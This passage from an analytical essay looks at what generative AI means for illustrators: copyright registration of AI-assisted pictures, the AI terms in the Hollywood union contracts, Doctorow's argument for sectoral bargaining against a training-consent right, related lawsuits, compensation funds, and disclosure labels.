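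Doctorow thinks this rule matters a lot to employers, because anyone may sell or give away a work that has no copyright. But clients can get around the problem by generating a picture and paying an artist for a few changes, which gives them ownership of the changes. A faithful redrawing adds little that copyright can protect, but a competitor may not know which parts are free to copy and may leave the whole picture alone. Clients can also keep quiet about using AI. They risk losing the registration if they knowingly do so in an application, but the Office might not have questioned Allen's application if his picture had stayed out of the news.

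A win for Allen would therefore have mixed effects on artists. Those who work mainly by prompting could own their pictures. But a publisher's employee who wrote hundreds of prompts could also count as an author, so the publisher could own the covers it generated and would have one less reason to hire an illustrator.

The Office based its conclusion on the tools available in early 2025. As generators follow instructions more closely, an artist who specifies the pose, the light and the expression may be able to show that she determined them. The Office has already registered thousands of works made with the help of AI, so the open question is how much of each work the artist can claim.

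### What the Hollywood unions won

Copyright law doesn't govern deadlines or whether an employer can make an artist use an AI generator. American screenwriters and actors negotiated contract terms on some of these issues after long strikes in 2023.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract lets a writer use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it. A company must tell a writer if any material it gives them came from AI. That material doesn't count as an earlier writer's work, so the company can't hand someone a chatbot's script and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, or reduce the writer's credit. Illustrators have no general protection of this kind when a client asks them to redraw an AI picture.

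The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, concentrated on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Its 2023 contract requires producers to get consent that describes the intended use. A producer that makes a replica of an actor during a job and uses it in new scenes of the same production must generally pay for the days the actor would have worked. Producers must also notify the union before using a wholly artificial performer in place of a person. The union can then bargain over the decision but cannot veto it.

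Animation artists, whose work is closest to illustration, got weaker protections. The Animation Guild's 2024 contract gives them notice when a studio requires them to use generative AI and a chance to discuss it, but no right to refuse. Some members campaigned against the deal for that reason. The guild had bargained without a strike while studios were cutting jobs, so it had less leverage than the writers a year earlier.

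These protections also last only as long as the contracts. The writers' 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026, so both unions had to negotiate over AI again this year. The animation contract runs until the end of July 2027.

Most illustrators can't bargain this way because they are freelancers, and few belong to a union. American labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively but excludes independent contractors, and contractors who agree on minimum fees can break competition law. Screenwriters also move from project to project, but studios hire them as employees. An illustrator can ask a publisher for the terms the writers won, but the publisher can hire someone who doesn't ask for them.

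### Labour law or payment for training data

The writers' union has the advantage of negotiating with all the major studios at once. Doctorow says this arrangement, called sectoral bargaining, is illegal in nearly every other American labour market, and he wants Congress to allow it generally. Unlike stronger copyright, such a law would not have entertainment companies' support, but he thinks artists could campaign for it alongside fast-food workers and truck drivers.

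He rejects the main alternative, a right to refuse or charge for the use of one's work in training. He first argues that training doesn't infringe copyright, because a developer makes temporary copies, measures them and publishes the measurements. He says Midjourney keeps about one byte per training picture, which is about 0.0003% of a 300-kilobyte picture. His own percentage is a hundred times too small, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

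But an average is a poor guide to pictures that occur many times in the training data. Doctorow accepts that a model can memorise those, and Chris Haughton's often-copied book cover is the kind most at risk. The law on training is also less settled than he suggests. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. The artists' class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and others has not yet reached a fair use ruling. The judge has moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

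Doctorow's stronger argument is that artists lack the bargaining power to keep a new right over training. He expects publishers and studios to demand it in their standard contracts, sell it to AI companies and use the resulting models to cut pay. Some game studios already make voice actors begin recording sessions by agreeing to AI training. He sees a precedent in music sampling, where musicians must now usually sign with a major record label and pay it perhaps $500 from their advance for each licence. He says the money typically doesn't reach the sampled artist.

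*Brave New World?*, from five British organisations, argues for the right that Doctorow distrusts. Creative Boom reports that it draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators and calls for consent, licensing, ethical training data, accountability and payment. Baroness Kidron, who supports the organisations, calls creators' work private property that the government has no right to give away.

Illustrators have a reason to prefer this approach that doesn't apply to most screenwriters. Studios usually own the scripts they commission, but an illustrator often keeps her copyright and sells a publisher only the right to use a picture in a particular book, so the publisher can't license it for other uses. Labour law would leave her out unless it covered freelancers. Doctorow replies that publishers' contracts have been claiming more and more rights, and an illustrator who needs the job may sign.

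Existing copyright law also does little for artists when a generated picture draws on their work but doesn't closely resemble it. A freelance artist claimed that Hachette had used AI to turn his art into covers for the novelist Sandra Brown. A New York judge dismissed the claims, at least for now, because the artist had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. A right to be asked before one's work is used to train AI would not depend on resemblance.

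Paying artists for the use of their work in AI training would probably not replace their lost commissions. Suppose AI companies paid $500 million a year into a fund for the makers of two billion pictures. Each picture would earn 25 cents, and an illustrator who made 400 of them would receive $100 a year. That is a small fraction of what many British illustrators reported losing to AI. The fund could pay more for the pictures that most influence AI output, but this would favour artists who are already famous.

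The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Doctorow supports collective licensing, in which a body collects fees for all artists and no artist can sign the money away in an individual contract. This would meet the British organisations' demand for payment, though not fully their demand for consent, because under many collective schemes an artist can't refuse a particular user. Sectoral bargaining that included freelancers could set deadlines and fees for redrawing, which licensing can't do. Artists need a right of consent to keep their pictures out of a model, but bargaining power would do more to keep them from becoming reverse centaurs.

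### Disclosure and credit

Artists who work by hand have a financial interest in honest labels. Suppose buyers would pay $150 more for a handmade picture but think only two thirds of the pictures sold as handmade really are. They will offer about $100 more, so false claims cost honest artists about $50 a picture.

A label that states what the person did, such as "drawn by hand, base colours by AI", would be fairer to artists who use AI for part of the work than one that mentions only the AI. Similarly, the writers' contract requires clients to identify AI material before the writer starts work. An illustrator who knows that a brief contains generated images can check their anatomy and perspective before copying them, and charge for the time.

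Credited artists get responsibility for a work as well as recognition. If an illustrator signs a picture that her client generated with AI and she only corrected, she may take the blame for its errors, as Hearst's freelancer did, unless her contract gives her time to check the picture and the right to remove her name.
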